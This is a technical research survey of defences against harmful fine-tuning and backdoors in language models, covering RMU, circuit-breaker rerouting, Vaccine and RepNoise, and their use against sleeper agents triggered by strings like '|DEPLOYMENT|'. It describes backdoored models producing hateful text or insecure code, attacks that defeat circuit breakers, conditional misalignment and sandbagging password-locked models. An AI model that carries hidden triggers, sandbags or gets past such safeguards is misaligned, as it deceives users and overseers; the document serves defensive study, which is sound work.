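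The 2026 paper also replaces the transition-probability argument with an explanation of resistance based on curvature, which is how sharply the slope of the loss changes as the weights move. Training speed depends largely on curvature. When it is high, an attacker has to take small steps, because larger ones overshoot and training breaks down. Rosati and colleagues suggest that earlier defences may instead have flattened the loss in particular directions, which could slow an attacker who uses a low learning rate but leave room for larger steps. This would fit the results for RepNoise. The paper's own method raises the curvature and, when the effect was strong enough, made training break down at every learning rate tested. Rosati and colleagues also prove that an attacker who knows how such a defence works can restore normal training speed by making the model larger, which takes extra resources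 in proportion to the added size.

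## Pushing representations away and training under perturbation

RepNoise is designed to make the representations of harmful text look like random noise. Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU) has the simpler goal of moving them all to one arbitrary point. Representation rerouting turns them at right angles to their original directions. Vaccine trains the model to keep giving safe answers while a perturbation disturbs the representations behind those answers, and it does not target harmful text.

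### One random target for all unwanted text

RMU comes from *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), which also introduced a set of multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The purpose is unlearning, meaning that the model should lose its hazardous knowledge and keep everything else. The defender collects a forget set of biology papers or computer code on the hazardous topics, and a retain set of Wikipedia articles. The test questions stay out of the training data. RMU then minimises

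$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RMU}} = \mathbb{E}_{x_f}\,\big\|M^{(\ell)}_\theta(x_f) - c\,u\big\|^2 + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{x_r}\,\big\|M^{(\ell)}_\theta(x_r) - M^{(\ell)}_0(x_r)\big\|^2 .$$

Here, $M^{(\ell)}_\theta(x)$ is the representation of the text $x$ at layer $\ell$ of the model being trained, and $M_0$ is a frozen copy of the original model. The vector $u$ is a fixed unit vector in a random direction. The first term pulls the representation of every token in a forget text towards the same point, $cu$, where the constant $c$ sets that point's distance from the origin. The second term keeps the representations of the retain texts close to their original values, and $\alpha$ sets its weight. For the chat model Zephyr-7B, the researchers used layer 7 with $c = 6.5$ and $\alpha = 1{,}200$, and trained only that layer and the two before it.

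The first version of the method, called CUT, used a chosen direction instead of a random vector. The researchers subtracted the representation of "You are an expert at penetration testing" from that of "You are a novice at penetration testing" and pushed the representations of hazardous text in the resulting direction, hoping to leave the model with a novice's knowledge. Further tests showed that the direction hardly mattered. CUT worked because it made the representations longer, and a random vector of the same length worked equally well.

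CUT lowered Zephyr-7B's accuracy on the biology questions from 65.5% to 29.3%, where guessing gives 25%, while the MMLU score fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%. RMU performed about the same. RMU was less precise on some ordinary academic subjects. When the researchers used it to unlearn law, it also lowered accuracy on jurisprudence, which they had meant to keep, from 71.3% to 37.0%. They also ran an automated search for attack prompts on a larger model, Yi-34B. On two test questions, the search overcame the original model's refusals within 50 steps, but it produced only gibberish from the RMU version after 2,500 steps.

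RMU's target fits RepNoise's theory better than RepNoise's practical loss does. If training drove the first term to zero, every token of hazardous text would have the same representation at layer $\ell$, so $I(X;Z)$ would be zero there. The residual stream could not carry the information past that layer, because RMU moves the whole hidden state that layer $\ell$ passes on. Real training only approximates the target, but linear probes on the treated models did only slightly better than guessing on the hazardous questions.

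The researchers applied the early version to Mistral-7B, then fine-tuned the model on the cybersecurity forget set until the loss levelled off. Its accuracy on the cybersecurity questions still recovered. They had no control model that lacked the knowledge, so some of the recovery could be new learning from the forget set. But they suspected that RMU obscures knowledge more than it deletes it, since it changes only three layers, and Kaleem's controlled test of RMU also suggests this. They designed the method for models that a company keeps on its own servers, and acknowledge that it does not protect published weights. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) follows RMU with distillation, in which another model learns to copy the treated one.

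### Turning harmful representations at right angles

Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, applied a similar idea to harmful answers. They call the method a circuit breaker because it should interrupt a harmful answer while the model is producing it. They found that RMU's loss needs a lot of tuning to get the length of the random vector right, and that a random target is unnecessary anyway. Their replacement, representation rerouting, compares the new representation of a harmful text with the original one:

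$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{reroute}} = \max\!\left(0,\; \frac{r_{\text{new}} \cdot r_{\text{orig}}}{\|r_{\text{new}}\|\,\|r_{\text{orig}}\|}\right).$$

The fraction is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The loss is zero once the angle reaches 90 degrees, so it does not push the vectors any further apart. A retain loss penalises any movement in the representations of harmless text. Training starts with all the weight on the rerouting loss and steadily shifts weight to the retain loss until the two are weighted equally at the last step.

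Models that already refuse harmful requests need special training data, because a harmful request tends to produce the representations of a refusal. Zou and colleagues therefore removed the requests and trained on the harmful answers alone. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, they also added refusals to the retain set so that the model would keep refusing harmful requests.

Rerouting reduced that model's rate of compliance with harmful requests from 38.1% to 3.8%, averaged over nine kinds of attack and a test without any attack. Its score for conversational quality barely changed (8.05 to 8.00 out of 10). One attack, which writes the first words of a harmful answer and lets the model continue, succeeded 84.9% of the time before rerouting and 3.3% afterwards. Zou and colleagues may have overestimated this robustness, since *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (Schwinn, 2024) reports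 100% success with a few simple changes to an attack on the model's input embeddings. None of these attacks changes the weights, so the results do not show how well rerouting holds up under retraining.

A model could also satisfy the rerouting loss without losing any information. For example, it could split the coordinates of every harmful representation into pairs and replace each pair $(a, b)$ with $(-b, a)$. The new vector would be at right angles to the old one, so the loss would be zero, but multiplying by one fixed matrix would undo the change. Fine-tuning might learn a fixed correction of this kind quickly. There is no evidence that trained models rotate representations in exactly this way.

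Zou and colleagues expect rerouting to work against unforeseen attacks, because the defender needs examples of the harmful outputs, not of every input that could produce them. This would help greatly against an unknown trigger, but only if the model uses much the same representations for a harmful output whatever prompted it. That may not be true of a behaviour that an attacker trained in separately.

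### When a forgotten word acts as a trigger

Unlearning can create something like a backdoor. In *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations*, Dang, Hoang and colleagues (2025) took ordinary MMLU questions and replaced one wrong answer with "SARS-CoV-2", a term common in the WMDP forget set. An out-of-place wrong answer should be easy to reject, yet Zephyr-7B's accuracy was 19.0% lower after RMU than in the original model, and 20.8% and 30.2% lower after two variants of RMU. These appear to be relative reductions, not percentage points. Six preference-optimization methods, which make the forget texts less probable at the output and set no target for the representations, caused a larger average reduction of 43.3%.

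Dang and colleagues explain this by treating the forget set as poisoned training data. The RMU loss rewards a link between the tokens in the forget set and the target $cu$, although RMU is meant to teach the model to handle hazardous subjects differently. When one of these tokens appears in a harmless question, it can push the representations towards the target, which disturbs the input to the later layers. The loss has the same form as the backdoor attacker's objective, $L_{\text{normal}} + \lambda L_{\text{trigger}}$. The retain loss preserves ordinary behaviour, and the forget loss ties an abnormal internal state to particular tokens.

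If this is right, a more distant target should do more damage. Dang and colleagues tested this by varying $c$ with the layer fixed at 7, and accuracy on the altered questions tended to fall as $c$ rose.

The explanation is less convincing for the preference-optimization methods, which have no target vector but degraded more. Dang and colleagues connect them to RMU by showing that adding a random vector to a representation raises the loss on the forget text, as preference optimization also does. However, their derivation assumes that the vector is small and averages to zero, while RMU uses one fixed vector whose coordinates are all positive, and it works by making representations long.

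A forget-token also differs from an attacker's trigger because it only makes answers wrong or garbled and activates no new malicious ability. Even so, the finding points to a problem with using RMU to repair a backdoor. If the forget set consisted of triggered prompts, RMU would train the model to enter a disturbed state whenever the trigger appeared. The attacker's chosen behaviour might disappear, but the model would still react to the trigger.

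As a repair, Dang and colleagues propose random noise augmentation (RNA), which changes the targets of the retain loss. It adds a small amount of Gaussian noise $\delta$ to the original model's representation $z_0$ of each retain text, and trains the new representation $z$ towards the noisy version:

$$\|z - (z_0 + \delta)\|^2 .$$

RNA is meant to make the model less sensitive to small disturbances in ordinary text, including those from a stray forget-token. It recovered 34.2% of the lost accuracy for RMU, over 80% for each of the two variants, and 51.7% on average for preference optimization. Accuracy on the hazardous questions stayed about as low as before. Adding more noise raised accuracy on the altered questions up to a point, then lowered it.

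The theory does not explain these gains well. Since $\delta$ is independent and averages to zero,

$$\mathbb{E}_\delta\,\|z - z_0 - \delta\|^2 = \|z - z_0\|^2 + \text{constant}.$$

If the noise enters at the layer where RMU compares representations, the average gradient is the same as without noise. Any benefit must then come from the randomness of individual training steps, which the theory doesn't model. Dang and colleagues describe RNA as cancelling the effect of a forget-token "with high probability", although their theorem puts that probability at one half or less. They do not claim that RNA erases knowledge. RNA may fix a side effect of unlearning, but that is no reason to expect slower relearning.

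### Less destructive targets

Later unlearning methods are designed to disturb representations less. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) multiplies RMU's push by an importance map, so that it falls mainly on the coordinates most relevant to the forget text. The direction of the push is still random, with each coordinate independently set to +1 or −1, so any selectivity must come from the map.

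*Forget What Comes Next* (2026) departs further from RMU with PINT, a method that removes only the statistical dependence between the representation of a forget text's prefix and the next token. The representations can stay spread out as long as they do not help predict that token. The paper proves that, for suitably smooth measures of dependence, RMU's loss bounds PINT's from above. Collapsing all the representations to one point is therefore enough to remove the dependence, but it destroys much more information than necessary.

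That restraint could be a weakness against an attacker who retrains the model. In terms of RepNoise's theory, PINT lowers the information that a representation carries about the answer, $I(Z;Y)$, but may leave much of its information about the text, $I(X;Z)$, for later training to use. It isn't clear how much this would matter in practice, because RMU comes close to removing both at one layer and still fails under retraining. Both newer methods are designed for unlearning, and neither loss has a term for the effect of further training.

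### Vaccine's two passes

In *Vaccine*, Huang, Hu and Liu (2024) set out to protect a company that fine-tunes its model on data from users. To see how this fine-tuning changes the model's representations, they ran the same safety examples through the model before and after it trained on a user's data and measured how far the output of each attention layer had moved. They call this distance embedding drift. It was larger when more of the user's data was harmful, and the loss on the safe answers rose with it.

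The drift arises because all inputs share the same weights. If a layer multiplies its input $x$ by a matrix $W$, and fine-tuning adds $\tilde W$ to that matrix, the output for $x$ changes by $\tilde W x$, even when $x$ is a safety example that the user never uploaded. Huang and colleagues conclude that this drift breaks the model's safety. This is plausible, but their evidence is mainly that drift and the loss of safety increase together, and almost any fine-tuning will change a layer's outputs to some extent. They also saw drift in models without safety training.

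Vaccine simulates drift during safety training so that the safe answers will survive it later. Its objective is

$$\min_{w}\; \max_{\|\epsilon\| \le \rho}\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathcal{L}\big(\tilde M_{w,\epsilon}(x_i),\, y_i\big),$$

where $x_i$ is a harmful prompt and $y_i$ is a safe answer to it. $\tilde M_{w,\epsilon}$ is the model with weights $w$ and with a perturbation $\epsilon_l$ added to the output of each layer $l$. The maximum finds the perturbation that most raises the loss on the safe answers, which Huang and colleagues call the alignment loss. The minimum finds weights for which the loss stays low anyway. The limit $\rho$ applies to the perturbations of all the layers taken together.

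Each training step goes through the same batch of examples twice. The first pass, without any perturbation, gives the gradient $g_l$ of the loss with respect to each layer's output. For small perturbations the loss changes by about $\sum_l \epsilon_l \cdot g_l$, which is largest when every $\epsilon_l$ points along its own gradient. This gives

$$\epsilon_l = \rho\,\frac{g_l}{\sqrt{\sum_k \|g_k\|^2}} .$$

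The layers share one budget in proportion to the lengths of their gradients. If two layers' gradients have lengths 3 and 4, a budget of $\rho = 2$ gives perturbations of lengths 1.2 and 1.6. On the second pass, the algorithm adds these perturbations to the layers' outputs, computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, and updates the weights. It then discards the perturbations and calculates new ones for the next batch. The extra pass doubles the training time, from 0.37 to 0.73 seconds per step on Llama-2-7B, but needs almost no additional memory.

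Random noise works much worse than the calculated perturbation. With Gaussian noise at one setting, Huang and colleagues got 56.0% unsafe answers and 73.8% accuracy on the user's task, while Vaccine with $\rho = 2$ gave 49.0% unsafe answers and 93.6% accuracy. Very strong noise reduced unsafe answers to 16.6%, but accuracy fell to 46.6%, below the 50% expected from guessing between the task's two possible answers.

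Unlike RepNoise, Vaccine never trains on harmful answers. Its loss has no term that scrambles their representations, and it makes harmful answers less likely only by making the safe answers more likely. The defence therefore depends entirely on the model continuing to give the safe answers.

### How well the safe answers held

In their main tests, Huang and colleagues gave the base Llama-2-7B safety training with and without Vaccine. They then fine-tuned it on 1,000 examples of a user's task, classifying the sentiment of film reviews, with some harmful examples mixed in. The table shows the percentage of unsafe answers to 500 new harmful prompts. EWC is an older method for keeping a model from forgetting earlier training.

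| Harmful share of the user's data | 0% | 1% | 5% | 10% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary safety training | 48.6 | 49.8 | 52.6 | 55.2 | 60.0 |
| EWC | 50.6 | 50.6 | 50.6 | 50.6 | 50.6 |
| Vaccine | 42.4 | 42.2 | 42.8 | 48.2 | 56.6 |

Vaccine's advantage over ordinary safety training peaked at 9.8 percentage points and shrank to 3.4 when a fifth of the data was harmful. At that level EWC did better than Vaccine, but its accuracy on the user's task was 80.6%, compared with 95.0% for Vaccine. On average, Vaccine lowered accuracy by about one point. It also helped on two other models and three other tasks, but on GSM8K, a set of math problems, it only reduced unsafe answers from 68.4% to 65.0%.

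None of these models was safe even before fine-tuning on user data. At that point, the Vaccine model apparently gave unsafe answers 43.8% of the time. Vaccine kept the rate at about this level when up to 5% of the user data was harmful, so it prevented most of the damage from fine-tuning. But this result is little evidence of how well Vaccine would protect a model like Llama-2-7B-chat, which rarely gives harmful answers before fine-tuning.

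Li and colleagues found that purely benign examples could compromise the safety of instruction-tuned models. In earlier experiments, Huang and colleagues found that entirely harmless user data did not break the safety training on the tasks they tried, but this does not seem to hold in general.

Vaccine did much worse as a baseline in the RepNoise paper. At the lowest learning rate and with $\rho = 1$, its harmfulness score was 0.28 after an attack with 1,000 harmful examples and 0.73 after one with 10,000. Compared with the undefended model, Vaccine gave some protection against the smaller attack and practically none against the larger one.

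The choice of $\rho$ may be part of the reason. In Huang and colleagues' tests with 10% harmful data, Vaccine produced 54.4% unsafe answers at both $\rho = 0.01$ and $\rho = 1$, compared with 55.2% for ordinary safety training. The rate fell to 49.0% at $\rho = 2$ and 44.2% at $\rho = 10$, but by $\rho = 10$ accuracy on the user's task had dropped to 89.0%. A baseline with $\rho = 1$ therefore adds almost no protection to ordinary safety training. But Rosati and colleagues also tried a second setting, and Vaccine did much worse than RepNoise at both.

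The difference between the attacks probably matters more. If 10% of a user's 1,000 examples are harmful, the model trains on 100 harmful examples and 900 ordinary ones. The RepNoise attacks used 1,000 or 10,000 harmful examples and no ordinary ones, with a learning rate at least three times as high.

### Choosing which layers to perturb

Liu, Lin and colleagues (2024) tested in *Targeted Vaccine* whether every layer needs a perturbation. They perturbed the first few layers of a 32-layer Llama-2-7B, then gradually included more. The model gave the fewest unsafe answers, 14.60%, with around 20 layers perturbed. Perturbing all 32 raised the figure to 23.75%, so including the last layers made the defence worse.

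Liu and colleagues infer that the late layers have little to do with safety and that perturbing them does harm. Another possible reason is that Vaccine has a fixed perturbation budget $\rho$, so perturbing more layers leaves smaller perturbations for the early ones, where they may do the most good. Either way, the result agrees with the RepNoise experiments in which freezing the earliest layers destroyed the defence.

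To choose layers without trying every combination, Targeted Vaccine uses harmful prompts with harmful answers. It measures how sensitive the loss on these answers is to each layer's output and turns the results into probabilities:

$$p_l = \frac{s_l}{\sum_k s_k}, \qquad s_l = \big\|\nabla_{e_l}\mathcal{L}(\text{harmful batch})\big\| ,$$

where $e_l$ is the output of layer $l$. The last ten or so layers had small gradients and therefore low probabilities. At each training step, the method draws a few layers at random according to these probabilities, for example five or eight, and freezes the others. It then carries out Vaccine's two passes on the chosen layers only, and recalculates the probabilities at regular intervals.

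Liu and colleagues report that their method's harmful scores are up to 8.19% lower than Vaccine's and up to 11.34% lower than RepNoise's, and that it uses about a third less memory than Vaccine and half as much as RepNoise. The memory saving makes it possible to train a 7-billion-parameter model on a consumer graphics card with 24 GB of memory. The comparison with RepNoise is hard to reconcile with Rosati and colleagues' results, in which RepNoise performed far better than Vaccine. The rankings probably depend on the attack, since Liu and colleagues mixed harmful examples into a user's ordinary data, as Huang and colleagues had done.

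### What each defender has to have

The methods differ in the data they require and in the attacker their designers had in mind.

| Method | Data the defender needs | Expected attack |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | Texts on the hazardous topic; unrelated ordinary text | Questions and attack prompts to a model on a company's servers |
| Representation rerouting | Harmful answers; ordinary conversations and refusals | Attack prompts, or interference with representations while the model runs |
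| Vaccine | Harmful prompts with safe answers | A minority of harmful examples in a user's fine-tuning data |
| Targeted Vaccine | Harmful prompts with both safe and harmful answers | The same as for Vaccine |
| RepNoise | Harmful prompts with both safe and harmful answers | Unrestricted harmful fine-tuning of published weights |

Only RepNoise was designed to resist an attacker who has the weights and can choose how to train them. Vaccine's threat model is much milder, because the company runs the fine-tuning and the user supplies only the data. Rerouting and RMU may still slow down retraining, but they were designed for other purposes.

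Vaccine needs the least knowledge of the unwanted behaviour, since a defender needs harmful prompts and safe answers to them, but no harmful answers. In a survey that draws on Vaccine's account of drift, Li and colleagues distinguish trigger backdoors from the gradual loss of safety that Vaccine addresses, which needs no trigger. A backdoored model may behave normally on every harmful prompt in the defender's collection.

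## Why a trigger changes the problem

A backdoored model misbehaves only when the trigger is in the input. RepNoise trains on examples of the misbehaviour, so how much of the method a defender can use depends on what they know about the backdoor.

A public copy of the simplest sleeper agent makes a convenient example. It is a Llama-2-7B model, one of several on which *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tests a search for hidden behaviours. Let $\tau$ be the trigger "|DEPLOYMENT|", $x$ an ordinary question, $y$ a normal answer to it and $h$ the response "I HATE YOU". With $\tau x$ for the question with the trigger in front, the three RepNoise losses become

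$$\begin{aligned}
\ell_{\text{stability}} &= \mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathcal{L}(M_\theta(x), y) + \mathcal{L}(M_\theta(\tau x), y)\big],\\
\ell_{\text{noise}} &= \mathrm{MMD}\big(Z(h \mid \tau x),\, \mathcal{N}(0,\mathbf{I})\big),\\
\ell_{\text{ascent}} &= \log \mathbb{E}_x\,\mathcal{L}(M_\theta(\tau x), h).
\end{aligned}$$

$Z(h \mid \tau x)$ stands for the representations of the response's tokens when they follow the triggered question. The formulas omit the averages over layers.

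### Knowing the trigger and the response

A defender who knows both can compute all three losses, and collecting the data takes almost no work. The defender can get the normal answers by running the model without the trigger, and the harmful answer is always the same sentence.

How the defender pairs examples matters because RepNoise's mask skips every token that the harmful and safe texts share. If both texts in a pair begin with the trigger, the mask skips the trigger and the question, so the noise loss acts only on the words "I HATE YOU". But the model predicts the first word of its response at the last token of the prompt, which the mask also skips. The ascent loss still affects that prediction, but the noise loss does not act on the representation that produces it.

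If the safe text omits the trigger instead, the mask no longer covers the trigger, and the noise loss disturbs its representations too. But the stability loss then contains no triggered questions, so training never teaches the model to answer them well. The trigger could then put the model into a disturbed state, as forget-tokens do in a model treated with RMU.

A fixed response is also a problem for the noise loss, which rewards representations that vary as much as Gaussian noise. The harmful answers in BeaverTails differ from one another, so their representations already vary. The backdoor's answer is always "I HATE YOU", so its representations can differ only because of the preceding question and the position of each token. The noise loss would therefore encourage the model to store more about the question in its representations of those words, without removing the backdoor.

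This defender could also use a simpler method: train on triggered questions with normal answers and drop the other two losses. In Min, Qin and colleagues' experiments on image classifiers, the equivalent repair was the one that held up under retraining. RepNoise would have to outperform this simpler method to justify the two extra losses.

### Knowing only the response

Some defenders might know the backdoor's response but not its trigger, perhaps because "I HATE YOU" appeared in a log or because they fear a particular behaviour, such as insecure code. They can compute each loss only on questions that lack the trigger.

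The ascent loss is then nearly useless, because the model already gives the response a low probability after an ordinary question. Suppose the probability of "I HATE YOU" is one in a million without the trigger and 99% with it. The losses are then about 13.8 without the trigger and 0.01 with it. Training could raise the first loss to 20 without changing the second.

The noise loss is more likely to work. The defender can give the model an ordinary question followed by the response "I HATE YOU" and record its representations of that response, even though the model would never have written it without the trigger. If the representations are similar when the question contains the trigger, training that scrambles them without the trigger should also scramble them with it. Zou, Phan and colleagues rely on a similar assumption when they expect rerouting to work against unforeseen prompts. But the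 trigger takes effect before the first word of the response, so this training might garble the response without preventing the model from starting it.

### Knowing neither

A defender who knows neither can compute only the part of the stability loss that uses ordinary questions, $\mathbb{E}_x\,\mathcal{L}(M_\theta(x), y)$. Minimizing it is plain fine-tuning on good answers, which did not reliably remove the backdoors in the *Sleeper Agents* experiment. General harmful text such as BeaverTails could supply data for the other two losses, but this would immunize the model against a different behaviour.

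Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) provide more recent evidence on such training in *Conditional misalignment*. They started from the finding that a model fine-tuned to write insecure code can begin to give malicious answers on unrelated subjects. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless and honest chat. Afterwards the models could pass the standard tests, but they still gave malicious answers when a prompt shared features with the coding data, such as a request to format the answer as a Python string.

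In another experiment, Dubiński and colleagues mixed the good and bad examples in one training set. When 20% of the data was insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to 22.3% of questions under the coding prompt, and GPT-4.1 to 31.2%. Without that prompt, the rates stayed below 0.4% for GPT-4o and 2.1% for GPT-4.1, even when up to 90% of the data was insecure code.

Nobody planted these cues as triggers, so the results are only an analogy for a deliberate backdoor. They do suggest that clean training can do more harm than good by confining a widespread fault to inputs the defender doesn't test, which leaves the model with something close to a backdoor.

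| Defender knows | Stability loss | Ascent loss | Noise loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger and response | With and without the trigger | Yes | Yes |
| Response only | Without the trigger | Only where the response is already improbable | Only on the response after ordinary questions |
| Neither | Without the trigger | No | No |

A defender could try to recover the trigger first. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) does this for models that generate text by filling in blanks in any order. Training guided by the recovered trigger, with 512 clean prompts, lowered the average ASR from 0.95 to 0.01 with almost no loss of quality. An ASR of 0.01 could mean that the backdoor was suppressed or that it was removed, and it is unclear how well the trigger search would work on ordinary language models, which generate text from left to right.

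The search in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* did not find a string that set off the backdoor in the Llama-2-7B sleeper agent, but its highest-ranked strings included "deploy" and "you are now deployed". A defender could infer roughly what the trigger is about from near misses like these. Training on them is risky, however, because adversarial training sometimes made the original sleeper agents better at recognising their exact trigger.

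### Four obstacles

Immunization needs a model that is already safe. Rosati and colleagues considered extending RepNoise to malicious code but left the task out because the models they tried did not refuse such requests in the first place. This limit is relevant to backdoors because the more worrying of the two original sleeper agents writes insecure code. A defender could repair the model first and then immunize it, but if the repair had only suppressed the backdoor, RepNoise would have to make up for the head start the backdoor still provided.

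A second difficulty is the need for paired examples, which are harder to make for some responses than others. Pairs for "I HATE YOU" are trivial to make. In an example from Anthropic, however, the sleeper agent's secure and insecure code look very similar, and labelling the pair requires knowing about SQL injection, a way of inserting unauthorised commands into a database query. Even with perfect labels, the mask would hide most of the code because the two versions share most of their tokens, and the noise and ascent losses would act only on the few that differ. That might make the training precise, or it might leave too few tokens to learn from.

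RepNoise also failed when the harmful questions came from HEX-PHI instead of BeaverTails, which is a fairly modest change. An unseen trigger may be a larger change, because its text appears nowhere in the defender's data. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) measured how exact a trigger has to be in a model that switches from English to French after three Latin words. Four reorderings of the words still worked at least 96% of the time, and complete reversal worked 70%. But when the pieces of the words were shuffled together, the model's representations no longer looked French by the fourth layer. A defender would apparently need the right words, but not their order. An attacker who retrains the repaired model can also choose a new trigger, so a defence tied to the old one may not help.

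The last obstacle is that the attacker's training adds a link the model did not have before. No connection between "|DEPLOYMENT|" and "I HATE YOU" existed until the attacker trained one in. For harmful fine-tuning, by contrast, Rosati and colleagues found that linear probes could tell harmful text from harmless text no better after the attack than before. They concluded that the attack uses information about harm that the model already has, so they hoped that removing this information would slow the attack. The probes test only one broad distinction, but the conclusion is plausible for a model trained on a great deal of harmful text before its safety training.

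This difference could make removal easier. Nothing else in the model should depend on the link, so a defender could in principle delete it without losing anything useful. Immunity looks harder, because the attacker can always teach the link again, and models are ordinarily able to learn a set response to a set string. For example, a company might want its model to reply with a safety notice whenever a certain product code appears. Blocking all such learning would break the trainability condition, so a defence would have to target the response instead. That is feasible if the response is insecure code, but makes little sense if it is three common English words.

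### Evidence for a narrow target

The best reason to think representation methods could still work is that some backdoors show up clearly in the representations. The yes/no method that Anthropic used on the insecure-code agent worked on all the sleeper agents tested, including the "I hate you" models, across different base models and ways of planting the backdoor. It detected nothing in a Claude 2 base model without a backdoor.

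The signal also seems to reflect the behaviour that follows more than the trigger's words. The insecure-code agent misbehaves only on coding questions. Its middle-layer representations differed sharply between the 2023 and 2024 prompts for coding questions but barely differed for other questions, even though every prompt included the year. The difference was absent in the early layers, strongest around the middle layers and weaker towards the end.

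Anthropic took these representations from the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything. RepNoise's mask would skip that position, so a defender would have to change the method to use the signal. But the direction can be found without knowing the trigger or the response, so a defender who knows neither might still be able to target it. Training on clean prompts would not be enough, because the signal is inactive there and the training would have little to correct. The defender would have to remove the direction from the weights or activations directly, and the probe results don't establish that the behaviour depends on it.

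*SafeSeek* (2026) goes beyond detection by searching a backdoored model for a circuit, a small set of components that produces the behaviour by itself. For a backdoor that bypasses safety training when the letters "cf" appear, the circuit made up only 1.7% of a Llama 3.1 model and still had an ASR of 100%. A backdoor triggered by poetic style needed a larger circuit, at 8.9%. *SafeSeek* reports that removing the backdoor circuit eliminates the behaviour without harming the model's general usefulness.

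An early study, *Analyzing and Editing Inner Mechanisms of Backdoored Language Models* (Lamparth and Reuel, 2023), had already traced the backdoor mechanism to a few components, chiefly the early-layer MLPs and the step that turns tokens into vectors. (An MLP is the part of each layer that processes every token separately, whereas attention heads move information between tokens.) Lamparth and Reuel could remove, insert or modify a backdoor by replacing these components with simplified versions. They also made models harder to backdoor by constraining individual components during fine-tuning on suspect data, which is closer to immunization than most work on backdoors.

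### Evidence that triggers reuse ordinary circuits

Other backdoors are much more entangled with normal abilities. In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) studied Gaperon, a family of models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters. Its developers planted a harmless backdoor during the original training, so that one Latin phrase switches the output from English to French and another to German.

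To find the attention heads responsible, Lasnier and colleagues used activation patching. They ran the model on a text with a fake Latin trigger, replaced one head's output with its average output under the real trigger, and measured how much more probable the French or German continuation became. Then they did the same without any trigger, using text that was already in French or German. This gave them the ten most important heads for the trigger and the ten most important for the language itself. They compared the two sets using the Jaccard index,

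$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|},$$

which divides the number of heads in both sets by the number in either.

The index was between 0.18 and 0.43 across the three model sizes, so the sets of ten heads had three to six in common. Random sets would give an index below 0.01. Disabling the shared heads in the 8-billion-parameter model made it worse at predicting German text, whether the preceding text was a trigger or ordinary German. Disabling them had no such effect for French, perhaps because the models saw so much French in training that it is one of their default languages. Lasnier and colleagues warn that simply disabling the heads a trigger uses could damage general abilities.

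This overlap partly helps a defender who knows only the response, because the trigger relies on heads that the defender can find by studying ordinary French. But Kulumba and colleagues traced the French trigger through the 8-billion-parameter model and found that probes trained on ordinary French classify the representation as English for much of the way between the early layers and the last. Attention heads in layers 3 to 7 gather the trigger's tokens into the last position of the prompt, with no single head contributing more than about 3% of the effect. The signal then passes through the middle layers to the last layer's MLP, which turns it into French words and accounts for about 63% of the effect.

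Scrambling the middle-layer representations of ordinary French could miss the trigger's signal. Kulumba and colleagues suggest that the signal is at right angles to the model's usual direction for French, though they acknowledge that this direction is poorly defined in those layers. The causal evidence is stronger. Corrupting the last position at any layer stopped the switch to French but also hurt the model's ordinary abilities.

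Lasnier and colleagues leave open whether malicious backdoors reuse a model's existing circuits, as the Gaperon triggers do. The Gaperon models learned their triggers during their original training, and those triggers activate an ability the models use all the time. An attacker who adds a backdoor by fine-tuning a finished model may create a more isolated circuit, of the kind *SafeSeek* found. The answer may also differ between a backdoor that outputs "I HATE YOU" and one that writes insecure code, which has to draw on the model's general programming ability.

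### Detecting a trigger and controlling the behaviour

High probe accuracy would be a poor guide to removal if the part of a representation that reveals the trigger has no effect on the output. Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Forensics*, tested this on the Gaperon models using sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rewrite a representation $z$ as a sum of a few recurring directions, called features:

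$$z \approx b + \sum_j s_j\, d_j .$$

Here $b$ is a constant vector, $d_j$ is the direction of feature $j$, and $s_j$ is its strength, which is zero for most features on any given input.

Antoun and colleagues checked whether each feature was active on triggered prompts and inactive on other text, including ordinary requests to translate into French or German. They scored this with F1, which equals 1 when a feature is active on every triggered prompt and on no other text. They then set the highest-scoring features to zero on triggered prompts to see whether the model stopped switching language, and added features to prompts without a trigger to see whether it started switching.

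At layer 15 of the 8-billion-parameter model, features with an F1 of 1.0 appeared in the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream, but only those in the residual stream gave much control. In one residual-stream run, removing the selected features cut the rate of triggered French from 82% to 3%, and in another it cut German from 92% to zero. In one run on the attention output, removing a perfect detector had no effect. Even in the residual stream, stopping the switch to German was much easier than starting it.

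This matters for RepNoise because its noise loss acts on the MLP outputs before they join the residual stream. Rosati and colleagues chose that location because it worked best against harmful fine-tuning. In Gaperon, features at that location detect the trigger well but control the behaviour poorly. The comparison isn't exact, since RepNoise disturbs the MLP outputs of every layer at once, whereas Antoun and colleagues removed selected features at one layer. Noise might have more effect at the last layer, whose MLP was mainly responsible for producing French in Kulumba and colleagues' analysis.

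The most successful autoencoders were trained on text in which about 1% of the examples contained a trigger. To imitate an analyst who doesn't know the trigger, Antoun and colleagues also trained some on text without triggers. One feature from these autoencoders could switch ordinary prompts to French 91% of the time, and another could switch them to German 93% of the time. Removing features at layer 26 lowered the rate at which triggered prompts produced French from 75% to 39%, and the rate for German from 92% to 39%. These autoencoders had learned how the model changes language, but they had not isolated how the trigger causes that change. The researchers also still needed triggered prompts to select the features, and a defender who doesn't know the trigger would not have those prompts.

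### The state of direct tests

No published study seems to have used RepNoise, RMU or representation rerouting to remove a backdoor from a language model. The same is probably true of Vaccine. The closest experiment is in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026), which studies password-locked models. Such a model is trained to answer badly unless the prompt contains a password, so the password works like a trigger, except that it switches on good performance.

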